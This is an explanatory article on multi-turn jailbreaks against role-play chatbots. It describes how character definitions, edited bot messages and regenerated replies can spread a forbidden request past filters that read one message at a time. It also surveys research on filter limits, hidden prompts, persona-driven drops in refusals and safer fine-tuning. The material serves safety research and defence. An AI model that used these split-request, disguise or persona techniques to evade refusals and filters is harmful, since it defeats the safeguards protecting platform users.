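# Multi-turn jailbreaks on role-play chatbots: character definitions, edited messages and regenerated replies

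## What can a user of a role-play chatbot write, edit and regenerate?

A role-play platform is a service on which users create characters and chat with a language model that plays them. A language model is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. One user might invent a sarcastic detective, or borrow a prince from an animated series, and publish the character so that strangers can continue the story in their own chats. On role-play platforms, users write much of the text that tells the model how to behave, whereas the company behind a general assistant such as ChatGPT writes most of it. Many role-play platforms also let users rewrite what the character said or ask for a different reply.

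A jailbreak is input that gets a model or a service to produce what its rules forbid. On a role-play platform, the input has several parts, which people write at different times. A user can make a split request, which is a forbidden request spread across several pieces of text that are each acceptable alone. A filter that checks one message at a time may then find nothing to block. Whether it misses the request depends on which text the service sends to the model each time and what it leaves out when there isn't room for everything.

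### Character.AI, Chai and SillyTavern

Character.AI is the best known of these services. Lee and Joseph (2026), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, cite a figure of over 20 million monthly users in October 2024 and report that the average user then spent more than an hour a day on the site. Anyone with an account can create a character for other users to talk to, according to Hwb's *Character.AI*, a Welsh Government guide for families. The company barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025. It hosts its own models and sometimes replaces them. 404 Media, in *Lobotomized Character.ai Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like*, reported that the app had dropped several models that users liked in favour of a set called Pipsqueak 2. A character written for one model may therefore now run on another with different refusal behaviour.

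Chai looks much the same to its users. *Prompt Guiding Explained*, an undated Chaiverse guide for developers, gives the number of user-made characters as about five million. Unusually, outside developers compete to submit models, which then play the characters that users have written.

SillyTavern is open-source software rather than a service. People run the interface themselves and connect it to a model, either on their own machine or at a company that sells access. It is useful here because its documentation publicly describes what closed platforms do out of sight. Character.AI can put safeguards in the model, in the text the model reads, and between the model's output and the screen, whereas a SillyTavern user meets only the safeguards of whoever made or hosts the model.

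### Where the text comes from

User-controlled text enters a chat in four places: the character definition, the message box, edited messages and regenerated alternatives.

The character definition is the text a character's creator writes to specify who the model plays. Services divide it into fields. On Character.AI, according to Lee and Joseph, a creator can fill in a name, a short description that appears in listings, a greeting, a long description of up to 500 characters, and a free-form field of up to 32,000 characters (more than 5,000 English words), which the company calls the definition. The greeting is the character's opening message. It sets the scene for the user and gives the model a first sample of how the character talks. Many creators also write example dialogue, a short invented exchange in the character's voice that looks like chat history.

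SillyTavern has similar fields and a few more. A creator can supply several greetings for the user to choose from and can replace the interface's main instruction to the model with their own, as SillyTavern's *Characters* explains. The model's input does not include notes about the character's author and version.

The person chatting with a character may be a stranger to its creator or may have created it, since any user who wants a particular character can write one.

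Besides sending messages, users of some services can write text that lasts longer than a message and behaves more like part of the character definition. One example is a persona, which describes who the user is in the story. Another is a pinned message. In May 2026 Character.AI introduced Story Memory, which keeps pinned messages available in later chats, and Facts, a list of details about characters that the service collects automatically and that users can add to or edit (Kim, 2026, *Character.AI Expands Memory Tools Amid Legal Scrutiny*).

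An edited message is one that the user has changed after it was written, often one of the bot's own. SillyTavern's *Chatting* documents an edit button on every message, along with controls that delete a message, move it up or down the chat, or hide it from the model. An ordinary reason to edit might be that the bot got a name wrong or killed a character the user wanted alive. There is less public evidence about editing in Character.AI. Tech Issues Today's *Why Character AI's edit button goes missing sometimes*, a troubleshooting article, treats an edit button on the bot's messages as a normal feature that occasionally disappears.

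A user can request another reply to the same message, which users call a swipe, and choose which reply becomes part of the story without writing any of it. The replies can differ because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the software picks each token partly at random. SillyTavern can display these probabilities for some models and lets the user choose a different token, then regenerates the reply from that point, which combines editing with regenerating. RoboRhythms, a hobby blog and so a weak source, describes swiping as the main way Character.AI users get rid of flat or out-of-character replies, and reports a daily limit on swipes across the whole account.

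### What creators mostly write

The best evidence on what people do with these fields is Lee and Joseph's study, presented at ICWSM 2026, a conference on web and social media. From July 2024 to January 2025, their crawler collected about 3.0 million Character.AI characters from 1.27 million users, taking up to five at random from each user. It started with the users whose characters appeared on the site's homepage, moved to the accounts they followed, and continued in the same way until it had visited more than two-thirds of the users it had found. The analysis covers the 2,135,118 greetings that were in English and longer than 50 letters.

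Only 33% of the sampled bots had a long description, and 4% had anything in the 32,000-character definition field. The 4% may be too low, because the crawler read public pages and may have recorded a definition as empty when its creator had hidden it from other users. If the figures are accurate, the typical character is a name, a line of description and an opening scene, and the model improvises the rest.

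Lee and Joseph conclude that the large majority of the site appears to be "relatively benign fanfiction". Between 25.5% and 53.8% of the greetings are linked to a fandom (the fans of a particular series, game, band or celebrity), depending on whether one name associated with the fandom is enough or the greeting must contain a name of two or more words, or two names from the same fandom. The lower figure is probably an undercount, because human readers who checked a small sample of greetings without any such names still linked half of them to a fandom. Popular themes outside fandoms include school crushes, arranged marriages, mafia romances and new college roommates.

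Lee and Joseph are cautious about that conclusion because they studied how people create characters and have no data on what happens in the chats. Their sample leans towards popular and active creators and excludes private characters. Because of a crawler bug, it is also missing nearly all of some 194,000 characters with very long greetings. Someone who wrote a character to break the rules would have little reason to publish it or to state its purpose in the greeting.

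The study also found that 1.6% of the sampled characters accounted for over 80% of interactions, so human review of the most popular definitions would cover most of the traffic but almost none of the characters. Ordinary fiction on the site is often dark. The greetings include jealous and abusive boyfriends, bullies, and scenes in which another character catches the user self-harming and offers comfort. A filter that reacted to such themes alone would wrongly flag a large share of acceptable conversations.

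### How one reply comes about

The context is all the text the model reads before it writes its next reply. The model retains nothing from the previous turn, so the service assembles the context again for every reply.

In 2024 Character.AI released *Prompt Poet*, a tool for assembling prompts. Examples on its page on PyPI, a public index of Python software, show how the parts are joined. The finished prompt P is a function of three inputs, P = f(T, D, L). T is a template that fixes the order of the parts. D is the data that fills the template, such as names, the character definition and messages. L is the token limit.

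One of the examples uses Character.AI's fields. The finished text opens with the date and the character's name, title and description. The definition comes next, with each line attributed to a speaker named "narrator". The user's persona follows, under the user's name, and then a pinned message. The chat is next, in order, with the pinned message repeated in its original position. The text ends with the character's name and a colon, and the model continues from there.

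An example in a software package doesn't prove how Character.AI's live service works today, and real requests draw on more than the example includes. In *在 Character.AI 的提示词设计*, the Chinese translation of his post for the company on prompt design, Groeneveld lists the type of chat, ongoing experiments and various user attributes among the ingredients, and puts the volume at billions of prompts a day. Still, the example shows that by the time the text reaches the model, the creator's description, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies have all become lines in one script, distinguished mainly by the name in front of each line. Each message in the example consists of an author's name, some text and sometimes a pin. It has no field for provenance (whether the user or the model wrote the text), so a rewritten reply looks the same as an untouched one.

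Many language models also accept a second kind of label, a role that marks text as coming from the operator, the user or the model. The package can attach roles, but its examples use them little. In an early example, every part is sent under the user's role, including the company's own instruction to be helpful and never harmful. In a later version of the package description, reproduced by the software-security firm Socket, the instruction has the operator's role, but every chat message is still sent under the user's role, whether the user or the chatbot wrote it.

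Filters may check the user's message before it reaches the model, the reply before the user sees it, or both. The service then adds the reply to the stored chat and includes it in the next context. If the user swipes for a new reply instead, the service sends the same context again without the rejected reply, and the model generates another.

### What stays and what drops out

Every model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a service eventually has to leave some text out as a chat grows. SillyTavern's *Character Design* distinguishes the "permanent" parts of a character, which are sent to the model with every request, from parts that are dropped as the chat gets longer. Chai and the Prompt Poet examples work in much the same way.

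| Piece of text | Who writes it | What happens as the chat grows |
|---|---|---|
| Core of the definition (name, description, personality, scenario) | Creator | Goes to the model every time |
| Pinned messages | Either side, at the user's choice | Meant to stay |
| Example dialogue | Creator | Usually the first thing to go |
| Greeting | Creator | Enters once, then ages like any message |
| Typed messages | Person chatting | Oldest go first |
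| Bot replies, edited or not | Model, sometimes with the user | Oldest go first |
| Rejected alternatives | Model | Do not enter later contexts |

An example on the PyPI page shows how the tool cuts a 90-token text to fit different limits. With a limit of 80, the tool drops the line that introduces the example dialogue, leaving 77 tokens. With a limit of 60, it also drops the dialogue, leaving 44. With a limit of 30, it reports an error, because even after it removes the user's only message, 36 tokens remain in parts that the template protects from cutting, including the character's instructions.

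How soon early messages drop out of the context depends on its token limit. Chai's default, according to Chaiverse's guide, is 512 tokens, or fewer than 400 words, and the character's persona may take up half of that. At that size, an opening scene disappears within a few exchanges. Groeneveld's example for Prompt Poet uses a limit of 128,000 tokens. At the usual rough rate of four characters per token, even a full 32,000-character definition would take up only about 6% of that limit, and something a user wrote hours ago can still affect the reply.

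When Character.AI's method cuts text from the context, it removes a whole block at a time. This lowers costs, because the servers can reuse earlier work when the beginning of the context stays the same from one turn to the next. Groeneveld reports that they do so for 95% of tokens. However, the tool often removes more than it needs to, according to the package description that Socket reproduces. As a result, the user can scroll up to messages that the model no longer receives. The model also receives a definition that the user may never have seen. A filter that reads only the newest message has less information than either the user or the model.

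### Two safeguards, and what it means to break each

Role-play platforms can rely on two quite different kinds of protection.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline forbidden requests. Developers give the model many examples in which declining is the better answer and adjust its internal numbers until it tends to decline in similar cases. This makes refusal more likely but not certain. The probability depends on the entire context, so a character description or an earlier scene can change it even if it contains no request. A reply regenerated from the same context may also comply where the previous one refused.

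A filter is a separate program, usually a classifier, that scores a piece of text and blocks it if the score is above some threshold, without changing the model. How much text a filter checks matters most here. A message-level filter judges one message at a time, while a conversation-level filter judges a message together with the definition and the earlier chat. A service can separately choose to filter a definition when the creator saves it, or a message when the user edits it. A check on the model's original reply doesn't cover text the user later adds to it.

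The company's written instruction at the top of the context, like the one in the Prompt Poet example, belongs with neither. It is more text for the model to read, and how much it influences the model depends on how training taught the model to weigh such text against the rest of the script.

Refusal training is jailbroken when the model writes something the training was meant to make it decline. A filter is jailbroken when forbidden text passes through unflagged, regardless of how readily the model wrote it. On a service with both safeguards, an attempt has to get past both, so if the model complies but the filter catches the reply, the model has been jailbroken and the service has not. The rules can also differ, because a platform may forbid scenes that the model's developer permits, or the reverse.

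Published results are hard to compare. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that end in a forbidden output, as scored by a stated judge. When they test a model directly, outside any chat service, the rate measures only the model's refusal training. That fairly represents what a SillyTavern user encounters when running a downloaded model at home, but it leaves out any filters that Character.AI runs on its own service.

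## Why can a filter that reads one message at a time miss a request spread over several?

A message-level filter scores each message separately, although the platform's rules apply to the meaning of the whole conversation. A request split over several messages gets through when each message scores low but their combined meaning is forbidden.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define this gap exactly. A session S is a sequence of turns t₁, …, tₙ. The label y(S) is 1 if the session as a whole breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't. The filter computes a risk score g(tᵢ) between 0 and 1 from each turn alone and compares it with a threshold τ. It fails when

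y(S) = 1 and max g(tᵢ) < τ.

In words, the session breaks the policy even though its riskiest turn scores below the threshold. Mishra and colleagues also require that some other score that takes earlier turns into account reach its own threshold. Otherwise the definition would cover conversations whose harm nobody could detect from the text. Each of their turns is a user message and its reply, but the formula also works if the pieces being scored include a character definition or an edited message.

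### A mystery novel in three pieces

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot that plays the detective from an unpublished mystery novel. The bot's only rule is not to name the culprit, and a filter blocks any text that scores 0.5 or more. The numbers in this example are invented.

The filter gives a score of 0.2 to the character definition, which says the detective has solved the case. It gives 0.3 to an earlier message, where the user says the gardener is the only left-handed person in the house, and 0.3 to the newest message, where the user asks which hand held the knife. It passes all three. If it read them as one text, it would give them 0.9, because a truthful answer to the last question could identify the gardener.

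Adding up the scores doesn't solve the problem. The three scores total 0.8, but thirty harmless messages at 0.02 each total 0.6, so the filter would eventually block anyone who talked for long enough. A harmless conversation can also produce the same three scores as a harmful one, and no formula could then distinguish them. If the user's earlier remark had been about a left-handed gardener in a different novel, for example, it could still score 0.3, even though the conversation would reveal nothing harmful. Something has to read the texts together, because the scores don't include how the texts relate.

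### Why a lower threshold blocks innocent chat

A threshold of 0.3 would stop the question about the knife. It would also stop every innocent message that scores 0.3 or higher, and people chatting with a fictional detective write many of those.

A small error rate per message adds up over a long conversation. If a filter wrongly flags a fraction p of innocent messages, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong flag in an innocent chat of n messages is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In a chat of 50 messages, that chance is 5% if the error rate per message is 0.1%, and 64% if it is 2%.

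Real conversations also score higher than the tidy ones developers may use for tuning. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested the GradSafe detector on 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people. GradSafe calculates how training the model to answer a text with "Sure" would change the model's internal numbers, then compares that change with the typical one for unsafe requests. The researchers had the detector read three user messages at a time and chose a threshold using 183 AI-written conversations about topics such as cooking and travel. That threshold flagged 9% of the AI-written conversations but 91% of 2,000 real ones from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Not every flag was a mistake, because some of the WildChat conversations contained jailbreak templates or role-play safety tests, but the rate was still too high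 for any service to use. When the detector was limited to flagging 10% of the real conversations, its best version caught 51% of the jailbreaks.

For some attacks, no threshold is useful. Sheta and colleagues also collected 149 successful automated attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and ran Meta's filter Llama Guard 3 over the user's messages one at a time. The filter's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation, was 0.14, while random scoring would give 0.5. The attackers' messages usually looked more innocent to the filter than ordinary chat, so lowering the threshold would block ordinary users first. Sheta and colleagues point out that Llama Guard is meant to judge replies as well, which they withheld from it. Their result is therefore evidence of how little the user's messages revealed, and much weaker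 evidence of how the filter performs in normal use.

Joining the messages doesn't always help either. On Llama 3.1 8B, GradSafe had an AUC of 0.81 for the human-written jailbreaks when it read single messages, but only 0.74 when it read all the user's messages as one text. Sheta and colleagues think harmless text diluted the signal. On another small model, Qwen2.5 7B, joined text gave the best AUC, but this was 0.59, only slightly better than chance. Many filters don't read long text well, so the score of 0.9 in the mystery example assumes one that does.

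### Which text reaches which filter

Whether a filter reads one message at a time depends partly on what the service sends it. *TRACE* (2026) describes the released version of Llama Guard 3 as scoring individual messages, whereas Mishra and colleagues describe Llama Guard as classifying prompts and replies within a multi-turn chat. Both descriptions can be true, because a filter that accepts a whole chat will still read only one message if the service sends it only the newest one.

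The table below assumes the simplest setup, in which an input filter reads only what the user has just typed and an output filter reads only what the model has just written.

| Place | Who writes the text | How long it stays in the context | What the input filter receives | What the output filter receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character definition | The creator, who may also be the person chatting | The core stays for every reply; example dialogue goes when space runs short | Nothing | Nothing |
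| Input box | The person chatting | Until the chat outgrows the token limit | The newest message | Nothing |
| Edited message (one of the bot's) | The model, then the user | As long as any other message of its age | Nothing | The original reply, without the user's changes |
| Regenerated alternative | The model | As long as any other message if the user picks it; otherwise it never enters a later context | The same user message again, or nothing | Each alternative separately |

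Separate checks on saved definitions and edited messages would catch a text that breaks the rules by itself, but they would do little against a split request, because the filter would still score each piece alone. In the mystery example, the publisher's filter scored the definition and still missed the request.

A regenerated alternative adds no text from the user, but it gives the output filter another reply to judge.

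### What an output filter catches, and where it fails

However the user spreads the request, the answer has to appear somewhere in the chatbot's replies. If the detective says that the gardener did it, an output filter given the plot can block that sentence without the rest of the conversation. A classifier can often recognise much of what role-play platforms forbid, such as sexually explicit text, without the earlier messages in the scene.

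Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how much less a filter catches when it reads one message at a time. They used 582 conversations in which a user splits a harmful task into three to thirteen requests, and an AI agent (a model that can use tools such as email) carries them out. With up to 10% of harmless conversations allowed to be wrongly flagged, the filter caught 78% of the harmful conversations when it read only the agent's current message and 96% when it read the whole conversation so far.

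Reading single messages lowered detection by 18 percentage points in this test, but most split tasks could still be detected from a single message. Role-play may be harder to filter because a character can refer to earlier events without naming them, whereas an agent has to say or do something concrete, such as sending an email. The test also used one AI model to write all the agents' messages and simulate the tools, and its 10% false positive rate would probably be far too high for a chat service.

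An output filter fails when a reply's meaning depends on text outside the reply. In the mystery example, the detective can answer "the left", which names nobody. A more serious case is a character who says "I'm proud of you" after the user has written that she has eaten nothing for two days. The same words would be kind after an exam. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) recommends safety labels that cover the full conversation because earlier messages can make a harmless-looking reply harmful. It also labels harmful intent separately from harmful content. A user may ask for forbidden material without getting it, or get it without asking.

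The forbidden material can also be spread over several replies. As with the user's messages, each reply is then below the filter's threshold, although together they exceed it.

Finally, the model can disguise its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers got past an earlier Anthropic system that filtered inputs and outputs separately. Some testers scattered a request through harmless text, and some got answers that made sense only alongside the request. Anthropic then tried a single filter that reads the reply together with the input. Testers found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the separate filters. The new rate is less than half the old one, although two cases are too few for a precise comparison.

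Disguise can also make the model's answers less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues used two methods that combined scattered requests with disguised answers to ask Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one method and to 32% with the other. That loss matters to somebody who needs correct technical instructions, but probably less to somebody who wants a scene in a story.

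### The theoretical limits

Two theoretical papers argue that filters cannot, in general, be guaranteed to catch a request spread over several messages. What this implies for a role-play platform depends heavily on the papers' assumptions.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, treat a filter as a function that returns a text unchanged if it belongs to a set of permissible texts, and otherwise replaces it with something permissible, such as a refusal. Their argument about split requests has three premises:

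1. A forbidden text w consists of permissible parts e₁, …, eₙ and a structure S that says how they fit together, so that w = S(e₁, …, eₙ).
2. The user knows S, and therefore knows which parts to ask for and how to combine them.
3. The user can ask for each part in a separate context, where the filter has access to neither the other parts nor S.

If all of this holds, the filter can judge each text correctly and the user still ends up with w. Blocking the parts doesn't solve this, because they have innocent uses. In the extreme case the parts are letters of the alphabet, which any useful model has to be able to write.

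The assumption of separate contexts doesn't fit a single role-play chat. To write the forbidden scene itself, the model needs the relevant parts in its context, and the service can send those same parts to a filter. Glukhov and colleagues say that filters drawing on several sources of information would remain vulnerable to this kind of composition. That is convincing when a user collects the parts in different chats and assembles them elsewhere, but less so when everything happens in one chat. They also concede that a user who knows the structure may already know most of the answer; in role-play, a user who assembles a forbidden scene from permitted sentences has done much of the writing.

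The same paper contains a stricter result about output filters. It applies when the model can rewrite its answer by any reversible rule the user chooses, the user can reverse it, and the filter doesn't know the rule. Any innocent reply might then be a forbidden one in disguise. For example, "the roses need water" might stand for the gardener's name. A filter that treats every possible disguise the same way must therefore either block all replies or allow them all.

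This conclusion holds only if the filter must be certain. A practical filter estimates how likely a reply is to be harmful, and a remark about roses usually has no hidden meaning. Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledge that the result doesn't apply to filters that read inputs and outputs together, since such a filter may have read the rule.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to reach a different result. It assumes that there are many different innocent prompts, that the filter runs much faster than the model, since a slower filter would take too much computation to be worth having, and that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle locks up a message quickly, but opening it takes a long calculation that extra computers cannot shorten.

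Their puzzle uses repeated squaring. To open it, one starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a number n. This gives

r^(2^t) mod n.

The puzzle's creator knows the two prime numbers p and q whose product is n, and can use them to shrink the exponent 2^t to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). If p = 7, q = 11 and t = 10, then n is 77 and the exponent 1,024 shrinks to 4, its remainder after division by 60. For r = 2, the creator calculates 2⁴ = 16, while everyone else squares ten times to get the same result. With enormous primes and a very large t, the shortcut is still quick, but repeated squaring becomes too slow for the filter.

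Ball and colleagues then hide the puzzle in ordinary language. A program that writes innocent prompts uses random bits to choose between possible next words. They replace those bits with the puzzle and a forbidden request encrypted with the puzzle's solution as the key. Together these look just as random, so the resulting text reads like any other innocent prompt. A specially constructed model can recover the bits, solve the puzzle and follow the request, but a filter without time to solve the puzzle cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one.

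The theorem proves that such a model exists, but not that the models people chat with behave this way. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, but defend the result by pointing out that theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. Their other theorems on prompts also cover slower filters, but require a model that either shares a secret key with the attacker or has a public key the attacker can use.

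They also prove a limit for output filters, assuming that harm is difficult to judge from the output itself. The paper's example is a business plan that subtly excludes certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. A ban on explicit scenes is closer to this easy case than a ban on emotional manipulation, which is harder to judge from the output.

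Neither paper predicts what share of split requests a particular filter will miss. Ball and colleagues' construction fits everything into one prompt, so it doesn't need a split request. The failures that Sheta and colleagues measured happened simply because the filter never received the text it needed.

### What MT-JailBench found

Splitting a request also makes refusal training less effective, even though the model reads the whole context. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) compared harmful goals stated in one message with the same goals pursued over a simulated conversation. All three models gave much more harmful answers in the conversations. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan published Crescendo, an early automated attack of this kind, in 2024. Many others followed, often with very high reported success rates.

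Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, investigated where those rates come from. They divided each of five published attacks into the same components: a general strategy, a program that writes the messages, a method for revising messages that fail, a policy for when to retry or stop, and a judge that decides whether the attack succeeded. They ran their tests on four models, using 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection.

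The researchers first tested five attacks, each with its original settings and judge and up to 50 exchanges with the model. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges, allowed no restarts after a failure, and counted a success only if three judges agreed. The table gives the highest success rate that any of the five attacks reached.

| Model | Original settings and judge | Ten exchanges, three judges |
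|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5 | 81.1% | 25.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97.5% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.1% | 45.9% |

Measured success rates depend heavily on the choice of judge. One attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when all three judges had to agree, though the attack itself was unchanged. Requiring agreement may be too strict, since one overcautious judge can reject a real success, but such a large gap means the original figure was mostly due to a lenient judge. The number of exchanges also mattered. On GPT-5, the success rate of the attack that had reached 81.1% fell to 45.9% when only the number of exchanges was reduced, partly because the attacker had fewer chances to retry.

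Zhang and colleagues then fixed the budget and the judges and swapped components one at a time. Changing the program that writes the messages made the most difference, and changing the methods for revising and retrying made a moderate difference. The two strongest attacks generated each message in response to the conversation so far, while the other three used messages planned in advance. Zhang and colleagues think this may explain why those two were stronger. If so, a filter can't rely on recognising a known sequence of messages, because the sequence changes with the model's replies.

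An attack built from the strongest components of other attacks did better than those attacks on 19 of 21 models. Its success rate ranged from 18% on Claude Haiku 4.5 to 99% on Ministral 3 8B, a small open model, and was 39% on GPT-5. A single judge produced these figures, so they are not comparable with the last column of the table. All 21 models predate the paper, which appeared in May 2026. In a smaller test, the combined attack still succeeded 79% to 86% of the time against GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B with added defences, one of which tracks the whole conversation.

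These results apply only partly to role-play platforms. HarmBench's harmful requests have little to do with fictional scenes, and the figures for commercial models may reflect the companies' filters as well as refusal training. The attackers could retry a message or return to an earlier point in the chat, much as a SillyTavern user can. But they could not write a character definition or edit the model's replies, so the rates measure how often typed messages alone succeed against a model that isn't playing a character.

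## What does a character definition do to a model's refusals?

Unlike the attackers in MT-JailBench, people on role-play platforms can also write the character definition. In most published tests, a model refuses less often when it plays a character. The effect varies greatly with the character, and some characters make the model refuse more often.

### Why a description changes what a model declines

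Learning to predict text teaches a language model to continue the speech of almost any character. Further training teaches it to play a helpful and harmless AI assistant by default. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) argues that this further training ties the model only loosely to the assistant character.

On that view, refusing is part of how the assistant behaves, and a character definition makes the model more likely to write as a different speaker. If the context describes a ruthless smuggler, the model is more likely to produce lines a smuggler would speak, and smugglers in fiction seldom refuse a request by apologising and suggesting a legal alternative. Refusal training has the opposite effect, making refusals more likely.

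The core of the definition stays in the context throughout the chat, but its influence can weaken. Earlier research that Lu and colleagues cite found that models stick less closely to an assigned character after a few turns because they attend less to the instructions at the start of the context. In one of Lu and colleagues' own conversations, Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, played a dealer in insider information and consistently answered unethical questions. After several ordinary practical questions, it behaved more like an assistant again and refused the next harmful question in half of the runs.

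Refusing a request can also conflict with staying in character. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for companion chatbots, simulates them by instructing a model to maintain the character's identity, relationship, personality and speaking style. A stock refusal in the voice of an AI assistant breaks that instruction. Some models avoid the conflict by turning down the role. In a transcript from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B declines to play a sadist and describes itself as a harmless assistant. A model can also refuse in the character's voice, which keeps the story going.

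### Villains, weakened refusals and hidden pieces

A model can play most dark characters without writing anything forbidden. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a method for testing whether models keep to a role, includes a specification for a video game villain who must stay menacing and never admit to being in a game. The villain must also de-escalate if the player gives a real-world safety signal, and must not make threats that mirror real attacks on people's identity. A model playing this villain can threaten the hero for hours within those limits.

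Other characters have traits that make the model less likely to refuse, such as contempt for rules. The user asks in plain words for something forbidden, and the model answers in character. A message-level filter can still catch this, because the request is in the user's message and the answer is in the reply.

A definition can also contain part of a forbidden request. In the mystery example, the user had to mention the left-handed gardener before a question about the knife became a problem. If the definition already contained that fact, the chat could consist of one question that seems innocent on its own. The model might not refuse it, since it doesn't resemble the requests in the model's refusal training.

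The persona experiments below put the whole forbidden request in the message, so they measure how much characters weaken refusals but not how often a character definition can hide part of a request.

### How much a persona changes refusals

*PersonaHate* (2026), which describes a way to generate hate speech for research on it, tested three commercial models by requesting hateful text with and without a persona, using 3,400 prompts each time. It counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as apologies. This method would miss refusals in the character's voice, so the real drop in refusals with a persona may be smaller than the measured one.

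Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, wrote 25 personas based on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits that includes agreeableness and conscientiousness. Each persona was about 50 words long, and most described ordinary temperaments rather than villains. The researchers gave four open models these personas and about 380 harmful prompts, and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the replies.

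Lu and colleagues used much more extreme personas, from a collection designed to make models comply. They tested 1,100 pairings of a persona with a harmful question on three open models. A language model judged the replies, and its judgments matched a human's on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

| Test | Model | What it counted | No persona | With personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PersonaHate* | GPT-4o mini | Refusals | 96.2% | 29.5% |
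| *PersonaHate* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Refusals | 100% | 79.9% |
| *PersonaHate* | Claude 3 Haiku | Refusals | 100% | 87.7% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Unsafe replies | 3.3% | 17.3% |
| Lu and colleagues | Three open models | Harmful replies | 0.5% to 4.5% | 65.3% to 88.5% |

The last two rows used different models and judges, but the purpose of the personas probably explains much of the gap. Describing a character's temperament may unintentionally weaken refusals somewhat, but a persona written to weaken them can have a much larger effect.

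The other three models that Li and colleagues tested gave unsafe replies 25% to 32% of the time with a persona. Two models that reason before answering still did so 15% to 18% of the time. The personas that were most dangerous on one model tended to be the most dangerous on the others, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.96 (1 would mean an identical order). A platform that learned which traits lead to unsafe replies on one model could therefore use that knowledge after switching to another.

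Li and colleagues also found that adding sample dialogue, in this case five harmless exchanges in the persona's voice, lowered the unsafe rate from 17.3% to 5.9% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 31.6% to 2.8% on Gemma 3 27B. The rate barely changed on two versions of Qwen3.5. Sample dialogue is usually the first text to drop out of a role-play chat, so any protection it gives might not last.

A persona can also make refusals more common. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests, from 53.2% to 70.9%. A safety monitor is not a typical role-play character, but the result shows that whether a persona increases or reduces refusals depends on the character.

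These results are good evidence that the effect exists, but all three commercial models in the table are now several generations old, so the size of the effect could be different on the best models of late 2026.

### Training a model to play characters

A company can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 8B on each of 95 characters from RoleBench, a public collection. On average, the copies refused 74.8% of harmful requests, down from 98.5% before fine-tuning.

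Earlier work cited by Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on any kind of harmless data can weaken refusals, so the characters may not explain all of that drop. But the characters do seem to explain the differences between the 95 models. The model trained to play Freddy Krueger, the killer in the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, refused 23.5% of harmful requests, while the Stephen Hawking model refused 88.9%.

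To reduce the loss, Zhao and colleagues developed a method called SaRFT. It first looks for training examples that might damage refusals. Each example consists of an instruction x and a reply y in the character's voice. The method calculates how likely the reply is under three versions of the model: the original, π_ref; the original with the character's description in its instructions, π_role; and that version with unsafe instructions added, π_unsafe. It then computes two scores:

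s_role = log(π_role(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

s_unsafe = log(π_unsafe(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

The method marks an example as harmful if s_unsafe is higher than the score for the character description. Suppose a reply has a probability of 0.02 under the original model, 0.06 with the character description and 0.08 with the unsafe instructions. Its character score is log(0.06/0.02) = log 3 and its s_unsafe is log(0.08/0.02) = log 4, so the method marks it as harmful. The original model's probability cancels out of the comparison, so the method marks a reply whenever the unsafe instructions make it more likely than the character description alone does.

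The model then trains on all the examples, including the marked ones, with the loss

L = L_CE + λL_KL.

The first term rewards the model for imitating the character's replies. The second applies only to the marked examples and penalises the model for moving away from the original model's probabilities. λ sets the weight of that penalty. The method marked 40% of the examples for Freddy Krueger and 20% for Stephen Hawking.

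The next table gives the average refusal rate on three collections of harmful requests, for models trained on ten of the characters.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

SaRFT recovered roughly half to four-fifths of the lost refusals, and its role-play scores were almost the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. Those scores measure how many words a reply shares with a reference answer, a crude test of whether a character is convincing. The method for choosing examples matters less than the overall result suggests. When Zhao and colleagues applied the same penalty to randomly chosen examples, Llama 3 8B refused 82.9% of requests, an improvement about 70% as large as SaRFT's, although its role-play score fell slightly. They tested no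 model larger than 9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

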